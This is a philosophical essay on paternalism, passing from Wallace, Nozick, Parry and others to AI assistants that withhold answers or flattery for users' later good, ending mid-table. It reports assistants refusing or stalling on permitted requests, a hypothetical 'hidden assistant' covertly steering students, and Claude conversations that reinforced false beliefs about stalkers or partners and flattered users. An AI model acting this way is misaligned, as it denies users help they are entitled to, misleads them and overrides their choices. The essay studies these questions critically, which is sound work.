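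In *Précis of The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016) argues that to regret something in the full sense is to prefer that it had been otherwise. To affirm it is to prefer that it had not been otherwise, so we can't do both at once. He also argues that our attachment to a person or project commits us to affirming whatever was historically necessary for it. On this view, the young mother can't regret conceiving her child, but this does not justify her decision after the fact. In *The View from Here* itself, Wallace writes that we can be "unable to regret actions of ours that were unjustifiable at the time".

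Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together. On Wallace's view, loving such a person may commit us to affirming the war, a conclusion he accepts and calls a modest form of nihilism. Some will find this too hard to believe and reject his account of affirmation. But anyone who accepts it has a very strong reason not to treat affirming an act as judging that it was right. Otherwise, loving someone who exists because of a war would commit us to thinking that the people who started it did nothing wrong.

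Cowart is a difficult case for Wallace's view. His marriage, legal practice and poetry all depended on the treatment, so on that view he ought to have been committed to affirming it, but he wasn't. He may have been inconsistent, or some burdens may be so terrible that a person can love the life they led to and still wish that nobody had inflicted them. Harman asks whether some aversions of this kind are reasonable, which would make it reasonable to regret even what was best for oneself. She considers torture as a possible example but finds it implausible that anyone could reasonably regret choosing to undergo it when that really was the best choice, and she leaves the general question open. Unlike her torture victim, who decides to bear the pain for a reason of her own, Cowart had decided not to bear his, which may be why he could be happy with his life for decades without ever being glad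 of how he got it.

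## Does a refusal stop the person's own good from counting as a justification?

Officials might draft Mara while she is unconscious, without knowing what she would say, or after she has refused. Either way she ends up with 276 units instead of 256, so if that gain is what justifies the draft, it should do so in both cases. Most people think the refusal makes a difference, but philosophers disagree about how. It may be a strong reason against drafting her, which a large enough gain could outweigh, or it may stop officials from appealing to the gain at all.

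### Why not let people intrude and pay?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictured each person as having a boundary that others cross when they assault her, confine her or take her things. He asked why a society should prohibit such crossings instead of allowing them whenever the intruder fully compensates the victim. Full compensation leaves her no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. Mara would need 10 units to be fully compensated, and she gets 30.

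One of Nozick's objections is that compensating people afterwards lets the intruder keep all the profit. Suppose a firm wants to park its vans in your garden for a month. You would accept £400 and the firm would pay up to £1,000, so any price in between would benefit you both. If the firm may park first and pay full compensation later, it pays £400 and keeps the whole £600 gain. Nozick saw no reason why the intruder should always get the best possible price, and thought that finding the price you would have agreed on required letting you negotiate. The draft seems to escape this objection because the whole surplus goes to Mara, but she also lost the chance to hold out for better terms, such as a shorter course or a place the following year.

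Nozick's other main answer is that if a society allowed compensated assaults, many people who were never assaulted would live in fear, and nobody would compensate them. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it a lucky accident. If a stranger then tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. People can fear one part of a package even when they judge the whole package worth having. Nozick thought that people wouldn't dread the temporary loss of a car in the same way. A year of compulsory training is more like the broken arm, so a draft would frighten even the twenty-year-olds who were never called up.

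That is a good reason for a society to forbid such schemes, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with drafting Mara. If officials came for her alone and without warning, nobody would have spent a month in dread. Nozick wondered whether people who grew up among random intrusions might learn to tolerate them, in which case fear would not be a very deep explanation. He also mentioned that allowing intrusions for a price treats people as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary disruption, which is closer to what Mara would say.

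Nozick's definition of compensation raises another problem for the officials. He said a payment compensates someone if it puts her on at least as high an indifference curve as she would otherwise have been on, meaning that she likes the whole package at least as much as being left alone. Mara understood the package and turned it down, so by her preferences at twenty the 30 units don't compensate her, even though her welfare rises by 20 overall. By her preferences at thirty-five, they may. Nozick asked in a footnote whether compensation should be judged at the time of the payment or the time of the act, and remarked that choosing the later time would encourage intrusions, "since time heals wounds".

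Nozick didn't want to forbid every crossing without prior consent, because that would rule out some very valuable acts. He allowed that someone may sometimes act first and pay later when reaching an agreement beforehand is impossible or extremely expensive. One of his examples is a man who has taken a vow of silence during a six-month stay in a monastery. But the obstacle must be "some factor other than the victim's refusing to agree". In the monk's case, the expense is in finding out his answer. Mara has already given her answer, so her officials can't count it as an obstacle to agreement. When she is unconscious, she is more like the monk. But Nozick did not extend the permission to acts that people fear, and he admitted he had found no precise principle for the rest.

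### A right over one's own good

Nozick's arguments give reasons to ask first, but they don't settle whether Mara's gain still counts in favour of the draft after she has said no. The LSE philosopher Jonathan Parry argues that it doesn't, at least when officials appeal to it. He holds that when a competent person rejects an intervention that would benefit her, others may not justify it by those benefits.

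Officials need Mara's permission to use her good, just as a surgeon needs your permission to cut you and a neighbour needs it to borrow your car. According to *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024), which discusses an earlier manuscript of Parry's, using someone's good means justifying what you do by saying it would be good for her.

On this view, Mara's gain is real. She still has a reason to train, and her sister may urge her to. But the officials can't use the gain to justify drafting her, much as a prosecutor can't rely on a true confession that the police obtained illegally. They need a justification because the draft takes a year of her life, and her gain was the only one they had. Without it, they are imposing a loss of 10 for no admissible reason, and raising the gain to 300 wouldn't help them. The view also explains why a burden can be prudent for Mara to accept and still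 wrong for others to impose, since her gain can give her a reason to accept it without being a reason they can use to impose it.

Parry's two short summaries describe the trespass differently. The abstract of a talk he gave in Cambridge in 2024 describes it as benefiting people "against our will", which suggests a refusal. The 2026 summary from LSE describes it as benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will". Under the second wording, officials also trespass if they could have asked Mara and did not.

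*Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) applies a similar idea to policies that interfere with one social group for its own supposed benefit, such as some forms of benevolent sexism. It argues that these policies are disrespectful because they selectively neglect or deny some people's power over their own good, and that this is wrong even when the policy does benefit them. If the government drafted only women, Mara would also have this complaint, and the 30 units would not answer it.

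### Reasons that a refusal excludes

Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion using an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his example, Ann, a banker, must decide on an investment after an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own judgement of the investment that evening, though it isn't a reason against the investment itself. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons, however strong they are.

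Enoch uses it to explain what is wrong with paternalism. Suppose a friend asks you for a loan, and you are sure, correctly, that he will spend it in a way that makes him worse off. Enoch sees nothing wrong with believing this, but he thinks it is wrong to refuse the loan because of it, since your friend's autonomy is a reason not to act on that particular consideration. The philosopher Daniel Groll gives a similar example in which a patient refuses an operation and the doctor takes the refusal into account while working out what would be best for him. The patient may well be annoyed, because he meant his refusal to make the question of what would be best for him irrelevant.

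Groll (2018) later put this in terms of a right in *Paternalism and Rights*. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors warn her that she may lose her hearing within a year. If her friend Rob hides her car keys, he violates her property rights. In a second version, she has no car, and Rob hides his own keys because he knows she would otherwise take his car with or without permission. Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her, even though he has every right to his keys. He argues that a competent person has a right to be the only one who acts solely or overridingly for that person's own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. Presents and surprise parties are usually fine because we can assume that the recipient has implicitly authorised them.

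In *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) doubts that a right of this kind fits ordinary generosity. In Sheintul's example, Amy gives a book to Sam, a colleague who enjoys reading. Amy acts for Sam's good and he hasn't clearly waived any right, but nobody thinks she owes him an apology. The gift is objectionable only if Sam has asked people not to give him books and Amy gives him one anyway, hoping to make him a reader. Sheintul explains that Amy has then taken over a decision that belongs to Sam. Sheintul argues that if paternalism always infringes one particular right, it is the right not to have others take over such decisions, but leaves open whether people have that right.

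Groll's right depends on why someone acts, so it is a poor guide when motives vary. Suppose two officials sign identical orders drafting Mara after her refusal. The first wants her to have the 30 units. The second wants a promotion and mentions the 30 units only when she complains. The second isn't acting for her good, so he doesn't infringe Groll's right, but he treats her no better than the first. Groll can reply that the second official wrongs her in a different way, by confining her for the sake of his career. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether he can cite her gain in his defence. On Parry's account, neither official can. Enoch's account also concerns the reasons people act on, so it faces the same difficulty as Groll's.

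### Weighing the kind of interference

Cholbi doesn't rule out the person's own good as a justification. On his "rational will" view, a paternalist wrongs someone by putting their own judgement in place of that person's, and the wrong can be more or less serious. A person needs three powers to choose for herself. *Recognition* is seeing an option as worth considering at all, *discrimination* is choosing among the options she recognises, and *satisfaction* is carrying out what she has chosen.

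The recovered alcoholic who censors what her child learns about drinking interferes with the child's power of recognition. If she exaggerated the dangers, she would interfere with discrimination. If the child had already decided not to drink, she could hide an invitation from a friend who drinks heavily, which would interfere only with satisfaction. Cholbi thinks this last interference is the mildest because the mother shares the child's aim and only doubts the child's ability to stick to it. Interfering with an earlier power is worse because it also shapes how the person uses the later ones.

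This ranking helps explain why enrolling Mara would be less objectionable if she wanted the training but kept putting off the paperwork. When she has refused, the officials don't share her aim, and they set aside the choice she made using her power of discrimination. It is less clear how Cholbi would compare drafting her with lying to her about the alternatives. To keep other wrongs constant, he chose only examples that involve deception, so we can learn little from them about open force. He also says the ranking compares only ways of interfering with the same goal, since stopping someone from getting to her church may be worse than misleading her about brands of pasta.

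Cholbi therefore judges whether an intervention is justified by weighing the size of the benefit against the kind of intrusion. Paternalism is a powerful objection, but a large enough benefit can defeat it. He doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given kind of intrusion, so we can't tell from his account how large Mara's gain would have to be.

### Van Oosterum's objections

Van Oosterum thinks that philosophers who exclude the gain as a justification can't explain why paternalism is sometimes permissible, though most of them accept that it is. He adapts a case from Richard Arneson. Tom is bitterly disappointed, perhaps because somebody else adopted the rabbit he wanted, and he intends to kill himself. He has rejected his friends' appeals and knows that he will probably change his mind. By stipulation, he is neither mentally ill nor incompetent. Van Oosterum thinks it would be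 right to stop him, but on Parry's view Tom's refusal seems to rule out the only reason for doing so.

It is hard to picture a competent person in this state, and anyone who doubts that Tom is competent can allow the rescue without giving up Parry's view. Someone who accepts that he is competent could instead reply that you can wrong a person without acting wrongly. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you stopped to help someone hit by a car, you wrong your friend but do the right thing. Perhaps Tom's rescuers also wrong him but do the right thing. Van Oosterum replies that something has to make the rescue right. If it is Tom's good, his refusal has disabled that reason. If it is something else, such as his friends' grief, the rescue isn't paternalistic, so the case no longer shows that paternalism can be permissible.

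This is a serious objection to the strict version of Parry's view. A defender could accept that only the interests of others can justify saving a competent person who refuses, but it would be strange if a friend who grabs Tom's arm could justify it by appeal to everyone's interests except his. Parry suggested a milder version to van Oosterum, on which using someone's good against her will is a trespass against her, but her good can still count as a justification. A great enough benefit could then justify the trespass, as the need to survive a blizzard justifies breaking into a cabin. Van Oosterum answers that this version would hardly differ from other views opposed to paternalism. That may be so, but the view could still be right, and it explains why people who help you against your will may owe you something even when they were right to help.

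Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious how reasons could belong to anyone. The fact that training would benefit Mara is about her, but it doesn't follow that she controls it as she controls her bicycle. A partial answer is that people already control some reasons that concern their own good. If you turn down my offer to help you move house, I no longer have a duty to help, even though my help would be just as useful to you. But this shows only that you can release me from a duty to benefit you. Parry needs the stronger claim that you can also forbid me to cite the benefit, and van Oosterum is right that an analogy with property doesn't establish that.

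Enoch and Groll face a different problem. If autonomy excludes acting for a person's good whatever the stakes, they have to say that stopping Tom is wrong. If a great enough good can outweigh autonomy, then autonomy is weighed against that good like any other reason, and Raz said that exclusionary reasons lose what is distinctive about them if they have to compete in weight with the reasons they exclude.

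Autonomy might exclude ordinary benefits from counting as a justification, but not very large ones. Raz describes a similarly limited exclusion. A man called Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education based only on the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience but not what justice requires him to do for other people. Van Oosterum objects that any threshold would be arbitrary. If preventing death is above it, it is hard to see why preventing excruciating pain shouldn't be. He adds that the threshold would come from outside the person, although the exclusion was meant to let people decide for themselves how much pain or pleasure their lives should contain.

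The second objection is better than the first, because van Oosterum's own proposal is no more precise. He would weigh all the reasons on the same scale and ask what strengthens or weakens each one. If a stranger needs help, for example, your being the only person nearby strengthens your reason to help without being a separate reason. Tom's good is a very strong reason because the rest of his life is at stake, and his autonomy is a weaker reason than usual because even he doesn't consider the choice that significant. This gives a sensible verdict but, like a threshold, leaves unclear how large a gain must be. Birks (2018), in *How wrong is Paternalism?*, also rejects the common view that paternalism is wrong, all things considered, whenever it interferes with a person's autonomy.

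### Where a veto might run out

Tom's life is at stake, his judgement is doubtful and he will soon change his mind, so we can't tell from his case which of these facts would entitle someone to override a refusal.

To test whether the size of the gain matters, suppose the training would raise Mara's welfare by 20 units a year instead of 2, for fifteen years. Her total over the sixteen years would be 546, more than twice what she would have without it. She understands this and still refuses. Her family might argue with her for weeks, and officials might reasonably ask her several times, but few people would think the police could now collect her. Someone can also approve of stopping Tom and still think Dax Cowart's doctors should have heeded the refusal he kept up for months.

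It seems to matter more that Tom's refusal won't last. His friends could hold him overnight and let him decide in the morning. He would lose one night but keep a choice he could otherwise never revisit, so they can appeal to his authority over his life as well as to his good. This also fits the idea that others must consult a person's will *adequately*, since one answer in the first hour of a disappointment may not be enough. But officials could use this reasoning to put off honoring every refusal they dislike, so the delay has to be short and the loss it prevents has to be irreversible. Mara's officials could keep her place open for a month on these grounds, but they couldn't draft her in the expectation that she will change her mind by thirty-five, because by then the year she refused to give would be gone.

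Parry and Groll both limit the rights they defend to competent people. If Fatima is ten and her father won't let her go to the concert, Groll thinks he does nothing wrong. A sharp line between the competent and the incompetent is awkward, because a small difference in competence would decide whether someone could block any benefit or none. Judging competence one decision at a time helps, because a man too drunk to decide whether to drive home may still be able to refuse dinner. Cholbi also argues that people deserve some deference even when they reason imperfectly. Whatever the standard, turning down a net gain of 20 isn't in itself a sign that Mara's judgement is impaired.

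When the burden is trivial, a refusal still counts, but overriding it is a smaller wrong. Sam's unwanted book takes up a little shelf space, and Amy can put things right with an apology. Cholbi's examples show that the wrong also depends on how much the act interferes with the person's agency. A friend who insists that you buy her no birthday present, so that you save money, interferes little. A friend who secretly disables the adverts on your computer because you spend compulsively interferes more, even if you never notice.

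Mild public policies are a harder case for Parry. In van Oosterum's example, a government taxes fried food to improve people's health, so Frida has to pay slightly more for the fried chicken she likes. If she objects, the government presumably can't justify the tax by appealing to her own health. It could still appeal to the health of everyone who welcomes the tax. Frida would then be paying a little for other people's benefit, as taxpayers often do. Mara's draft can't be justified this way, because it wasn't supposed to benefit anyone else.

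None of these limits lets the officials override Mara's refusal. She isn't facing ruin, a year of her life isn't a trivial burden, she understood the offer, and nothing suggests that she would have said yes the following week. Van Oosterum could agree that they should leave her alone, because he expects reasons of autonomy to outweigh reasons of well-being in most cases. But on his approach they would have been right to weigh her gain against her autonomy first, and in real life they would have to estimate that gain. Officials who believe in a scheme are likely to overestimate its benefits and to underrate what a year means to someone who has other plans for it. This is a practical reason to treat a competent refusal as settling the matter in all but desperate cases, even if Parry is wrong that it deprives the gain of all its force.

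## What do AI assistants withhold for the user's later good, and does it help?

Companies that run AI assistants now make small decisions like the officials' decision about Mara. These assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language, and people use them for homework, work and company. Developers sometimes make an assistant hold back what a user asks for because the developers expect her to be better off later. The burdens are slight compared with a year of training, and most users can stop using the assistant, but one company's choice of settings can affect millions of people at once.

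### Who switches the restriction on

The clearest example is study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. In this mode, ChatGPT asks a student questions and gives her hints instead of solving her problem. If she asks for the answer, ChatGPT reminds her that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025).

On an ordinary account, the student chooses study mode herself. OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* tells users to pick Study from a menu and to remove it from the message box when they no longer want it. The student is in the position of the Mara who agreed, except that she can also leave halfway through. OpenAI warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. At first the mode was only a set of extra instructions to the model. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI admitted that this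 made it inconsistent and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models. Behaviour learned in training would be harder for a student to switch off than a setting.

Other people can also switch study mode on for her. Some schools and universities with an education account can require it in ordinary conversations. The Study option then disappears from the menu, and a student who wants it off has to ask the administrator. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set study hours, during which new conversations start in study mode. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager can see these settings but can't change them. She can unlink the accounts at any time, but her parent gets a notification. She can also get round the schedule by continuing an old conversation.

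In August 2026 OpenAI went further with a separate version for younger users, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who enters an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with an assignment, ChatGPT can show a reminder that steers her towards study mode. She has usually just asked for the answer, so her case is closer to the one in which Mara refused. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement whether she can dismiss the reminder and get the answer.

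Break reminders, which ChatGPT has shown people in long sessions since August 2025, are milder. MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that the company measures success by return visits, not session length. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, but people also return to things that don't benefit them.

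The limits on companion chat, in which someone treats the assistant as a friend or partner, take away more. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 forbid ChatGPT to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A lonely sixteen-year-old may want these things, but OpenAI imposes the limits because of her age, and she can't turn them off. Her parent may be able to lift one filter, which covers romantic roleplay and other content, but the other protections stay until OpenAI recognises her as an adult. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a teenager can remove the limits by verifying his age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude website to be over 18.

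Users are least likely to notice that an assistant is withholding flattery. Developers try to train out *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with people and praise them. Someone who shows Claude a weak business plan may hope for praise and get criticism, without being told that a company chose this for her.

| What the assistant holds back | Who switches it on | How the user finds out | Whether the user can turn it off |
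| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick answers, in study mode | The user | She chose it | Yes, at any time |
| Quick answers, in some education accounts | An administrator | The Study option disappears from the menu | No, she has to ask the administrator |
| Quick answers, during study hours | A parent, or the teenager herself | She can see the setting | If a parent set it, only by unlinking, and the parent hears about it |
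| Quick answers, after a homework reminder | OpenAI | The reminder appears | OpenAI's announcement leaves this open |
| Uninterrupted long sessions | OpenAI | The reminder appears | The parental controls include no switch for it |
| Romantic or dependent companionship, for minors | OpenAI, by stated or estimated age | An introduction to the teen version covers its safety features | No, unless she proves she is an adult |
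| Flattery | The developer, in training | From published rules, if she reads them | Partly, by asking for a different style |

Whether users consent to these restrictions therefore depends on the restriction and the account. A student can get the same hints because she, her mother, or her university chose them.

### What the developers have promised

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company says it wants Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests" and to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". Amanda Askell, the main author, described this balance to Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026): "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

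In its passage on reliance, Anthropic accepts the kinds "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude should treat her differently if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, or if it can "reasonably infer" that depending on Claude isn't in her interest. Endorsement on reflection is a form of hypothetical consent, and a stated wish to learn is good evidence of what she would endorse. The standard based on her interests is separate, because Claude's inference is enough to justify treating her differently even if she would reject that inference after thinking it over. A developer who applied this standard literally would be using a balancing account.

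Anthropic is firmer that Claude should be open about withholding help. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping and shouldn't pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Businesses that build products on Claude may narrow what it does, so a tutoring company could presumably tell it to give only hints. Even then, Claude should be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere.

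OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* as its framework for how models follow instructions, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The February 2025 version, quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), allows the assistant to "politely push back" when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". The same version tells models not to be "a sponge that doles out praise", a phrase The Decoder highlighted. Pushing back means arguing, as Mara's sister did when she urged her to enrol, and is much weaker than refusing.

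OpenAI has also explained that most of the Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override, and that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". In December 2025 it added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), and it tightened them when it launched the teen version. So the company does roughly what Gheaus thought adults may do, imposing on teenagers, because of their age, goods that it only recommends to adults.

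Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, compliance ranged from 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87 per cent. Those figures are averages across the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model flatters someone who ought to hear bad news.

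### Hints against answers in a Turkish school

A developer who withholds answers assumes that giving a student what she wants now will harm her later. The best-known test of that assumption is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. It reports a randomised trial of nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

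Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes the three groups. One practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chat program much like the ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. Everyone then sat an exam on the same material without AI. The following table restates the results from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, with the control group's score set at 100.

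| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional resources only | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

The middle row is the strongest evidence that present success can conflict with later interests. Students with the plain chatbot did much better during practice than students working alone, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think the students had been using it as a "crutch".

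Students with GPT Tutor, which gave hints rather than answers, scored about a fifth higher in the exam than students with GPT Base, but no higher than students who had no AI. In Shiffrin's terms, the restriction prevented a harm that the unrestricted chatbot would have caused, and it added no pure benefit that the exam could detect. A developer can fairly say that a student who is going to use a chatbot anyway should use one that gives hints, but the result doesn't support telling a student who works happily from a textbook that she would do better with a chatbot. If a student who can't get an answer from study mode opens another chatbot, the restriction may not help her at all.

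The practice scores also complicate the idea that withholding answers is a burden. Students who got hints from GPT Tutor solved about 50% more problems than students who could ask for answers. If they wanted to finish the worksheet correctly, GPT Tutor helped them more. The burden must be something the scores don't measure, such as effort, time or annoyance.

Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had input from teachers, so the trial can't separate the effect of withholding from the effect of better material. A useful fourth group would have used a chatbot with the same material that gave full solutions on request.

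It is also debatable how much we can learn about a student's later interests from an exam without AI. If she will always have an assistant, being slower at algebra without one may do her little harm, just as Anthropic's coder may never need to write the code herself. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* includes one reply, that people need enough expertise to notice when the program is wrong. That reply is persuasive for basic mathematics but less so for the whole school curriculum.

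### What later studies add

Later work on unrestricted use mostly reaches similar conclusions. Microsoft's research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), concludes that general-purpose chatbots can damage critical thinking when students use them without built-in guidance, and that overdependence can weaken memory. It attributes these effects to students skipping "the necessary struggle that is integral to acquiring skills". Microsoft sells AI products, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The title of an April 2026 paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, states a similar result. A loss of persistence would be more serious than a poor exam mark, because it could also affect a student's work in subjects where they never used the chatbot.

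Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, has since worked on a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of Turkish private schools, which FutureEd describes. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, the draft paper on the spring 2025 trial, had not yet been peer reviewed. Sungu's explanation for the harm is that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with little input of their own, and that the material isn't good enough. Hints for students would not solve this problem, because it is the teachers who take the shortcut.

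OpenAI, by contrast, reports that its early evaluation of tools like study mode has shown "promising gains in student performance". If these are gains over ordinary study, they exceed what Bastani and colleagues found. But OpenAI was launching the product at the time, and its announcement gives no figures. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so the GPT Tutor results may understate what a good tutor could do now, though students would presumably also be more tempted to get finished answers from a better model.

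### What users liked at the time

Exams can't measure whether an assistant should have confirmed someone's suspicions about her husband. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both work at Anthropic. The researchers call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, or actions that don't fit her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, from none to severe.

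In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that people were stalking them. In others, it declared a partner abusive and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user seems to have sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

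An assistant could avoid this by declining to give a verdict on the husband, asking the user what matters to her, or checking that she wants its opinion. To find out what users would think of that, Sharma and colleagues examined a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

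The pattern held for only some kinds of harm when the transcripts contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users seemed to have acted against their own values, or taken over value judgements that weren't theirs, approval fell well below average. But the researchers often identified those conversations by the user's expressions of regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", so the low approval is unsurprising. Where users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average. Some of them had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most expressed no regret. People who don't know that a program has misled them have no reason to rate it lower, so their approval is partly a result of being misled, just as the approval of children raised in a cult is partly a result of their upbringing.

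The ratings don't show that users would have disliked a franker assistant. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody tried a more reticent reply on the same user. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The classifications are rough too. The software came within one step of a human rater more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-step scale, always answering "mild" would come within one step of every rating except "severe".

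Developers commonly train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generating 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest left the share of disempowering replies roughly unchanged. The scores didn't favour telling people what they wanted to hear as strongly as raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but they did little to discourage it, so a developer who wants an assistant to withhold a verdict has to train for that separately.

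### How long the studies last

Mara's full gain takes fifteen years to arrive. Bastani and colleagues ran their trial within a single semester, and an exam that soon after practice can't show whether the students with hints were better mathematicians, or happier adults, five years later. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they can't tell whether a woman who liked Claude's verdict on her husband in December still liked it in March. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a randomised trial from March 2025, followed people over time, but it studied the effects of prolonged chatbot use rather than the effects of an assistant that holds things back.

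Approval among users who stay in study mode is weak evidence for the restriction, because many of them chose it and those who resent it may already have gone elsewhere. Priebe's studies of psychiatric patients had the same problem with people who stopped answering, and leaving a chatbot is far easier than leaving a hospital. OpenAI could count how often students switch study mode off and how often teenagers unlink their accounts. Those counts would show how many people object, but not whether they later regret doing so. Finding that out would take a trial that randomly assigned people to an assistant with or without the restriction, kept in touch with those who quit, and asked all of them again years later.

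## When may an assistant withhold what a user now wants?

Tess is nineteen and has a mathematics exam in three weeks. One evening she asks an AI assistant for the full solution to a practice problem, and it gives her only hints. Compared with reading the solution, working from hints lowers her welfare by 1 unit that evening and raises it by 3 units after the exam, a net gain of 2. As in Mara's case, these figures stay the same whatever happens between her and the people responsible, here the assistant's developers.

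### Is a hint a burden?

If a classmate won't show Tess his solution, he fails to give her a benefit, but hardly anyone would say he has imposed an hour's work on her. A developer can make the same defence, because without the assistant Tess would have had only her textbook, and a textbook with hints is better than a textbook alone. If that is right, withholding the solution imposes no burden that a later benefit in the exam would have to make up for.

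The defence depends on what Tess was entitled to expect. If she pays £20 a month for a product advertised as giving step-by-step solutions, refusing her one takes away something she bought, even if the aim is to make her think harder. If she signed up for a tutor that gives only hints, she has what she paid for. Free accounts fall in between. Nobody promised her solutions, but if she has had them all term and the developer changes the setting in the week of a deadline, she loses something she had reasonably planned around.

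It also matters whether she can get the solution elsewhere. If she can easily open another chatbot, the refusal delays her by only a few seconds and probably does her no good. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor that never gives the solution to a live exercise on its own, but whose designers count refusing too often as a failure, because students who give up on it go back to unguarded chatbots. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory programming course to one of four AI teaching assistants, which differed in whether they used Socratic questioning or direct instruction and in how much they knew about the student's work. Students rated the Socratic assistant with full context lowest, perhaps because it is more annoying when an assistant can evidently see your mistake and won't tell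 you what it is. A low rating doesn't show that students learned less, but they can't learn from a tutor they have stopped using. The refusal burdens students most when they can't switch, for example because their school blocks every other chatbot.

Finally, the assistant has to tell Tess that it is giving only hints, so that she can decide at once whether to look elsewhere. If it gives a vague reply as though that were its best, she may spend the hour rewording her question, and may conclude that the problem is harder than it is. The lost time is a burden by any definition, and the developer has caused it. Anthropic's rule that Claude should be open about declining to help removes this part of the burden.

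Tess might have a complaint even if she loses nothing she was entitled to. Groll thought that Rob wrongs Fatima by hiding his own car keys, and Enoch thought it wrong to refuse a friend a loan because he would spend it badly. On their views, a developer that withheld solutions to save computing costs would not wrong Tess in this way, but one that withheld them for her own good might. Yet a tutor who refuses to write her pupil's essay is only doing her job. Developers sell the same assistant as a tutor and as something more like a calculator, which makes it hard to tell whether withholding is part of its job. In *Position*, a paper on AI and well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest letting users choose between a *concierge* that does what they ask, a *collaborator* that thinks with them, and a *coach* that challenges them.

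### Four ways to withhold the solution

Suppose that Tess does bear a burden and could have any of four assistants. The first gives hints because she turned on that setting, and she can turn it off. The second gives hints by default, but a notice tells her so and she can get the solution with one click. The third, the persistent assistant, gives hints that she knows about but can't switch off, even after she explains that she understands the effect on her exam and wants the solution anyway. The fourth, the hidden assistant, steers her away from solutions because its developer trained it to do this to students and told nobody.

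| Version | Balancing account | Contractualism | Consent account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She chose the setting | Permissible, because she gains 2 | Permissible, because she has both the gain and control of her evening | Permissible while she leaves it on |
| Disclosed default she can turn off | Permissible, because she gains 2 | Permissible, because avoiding it costs her almost nothing | Permissible if she saw the notice and left the setting alone |
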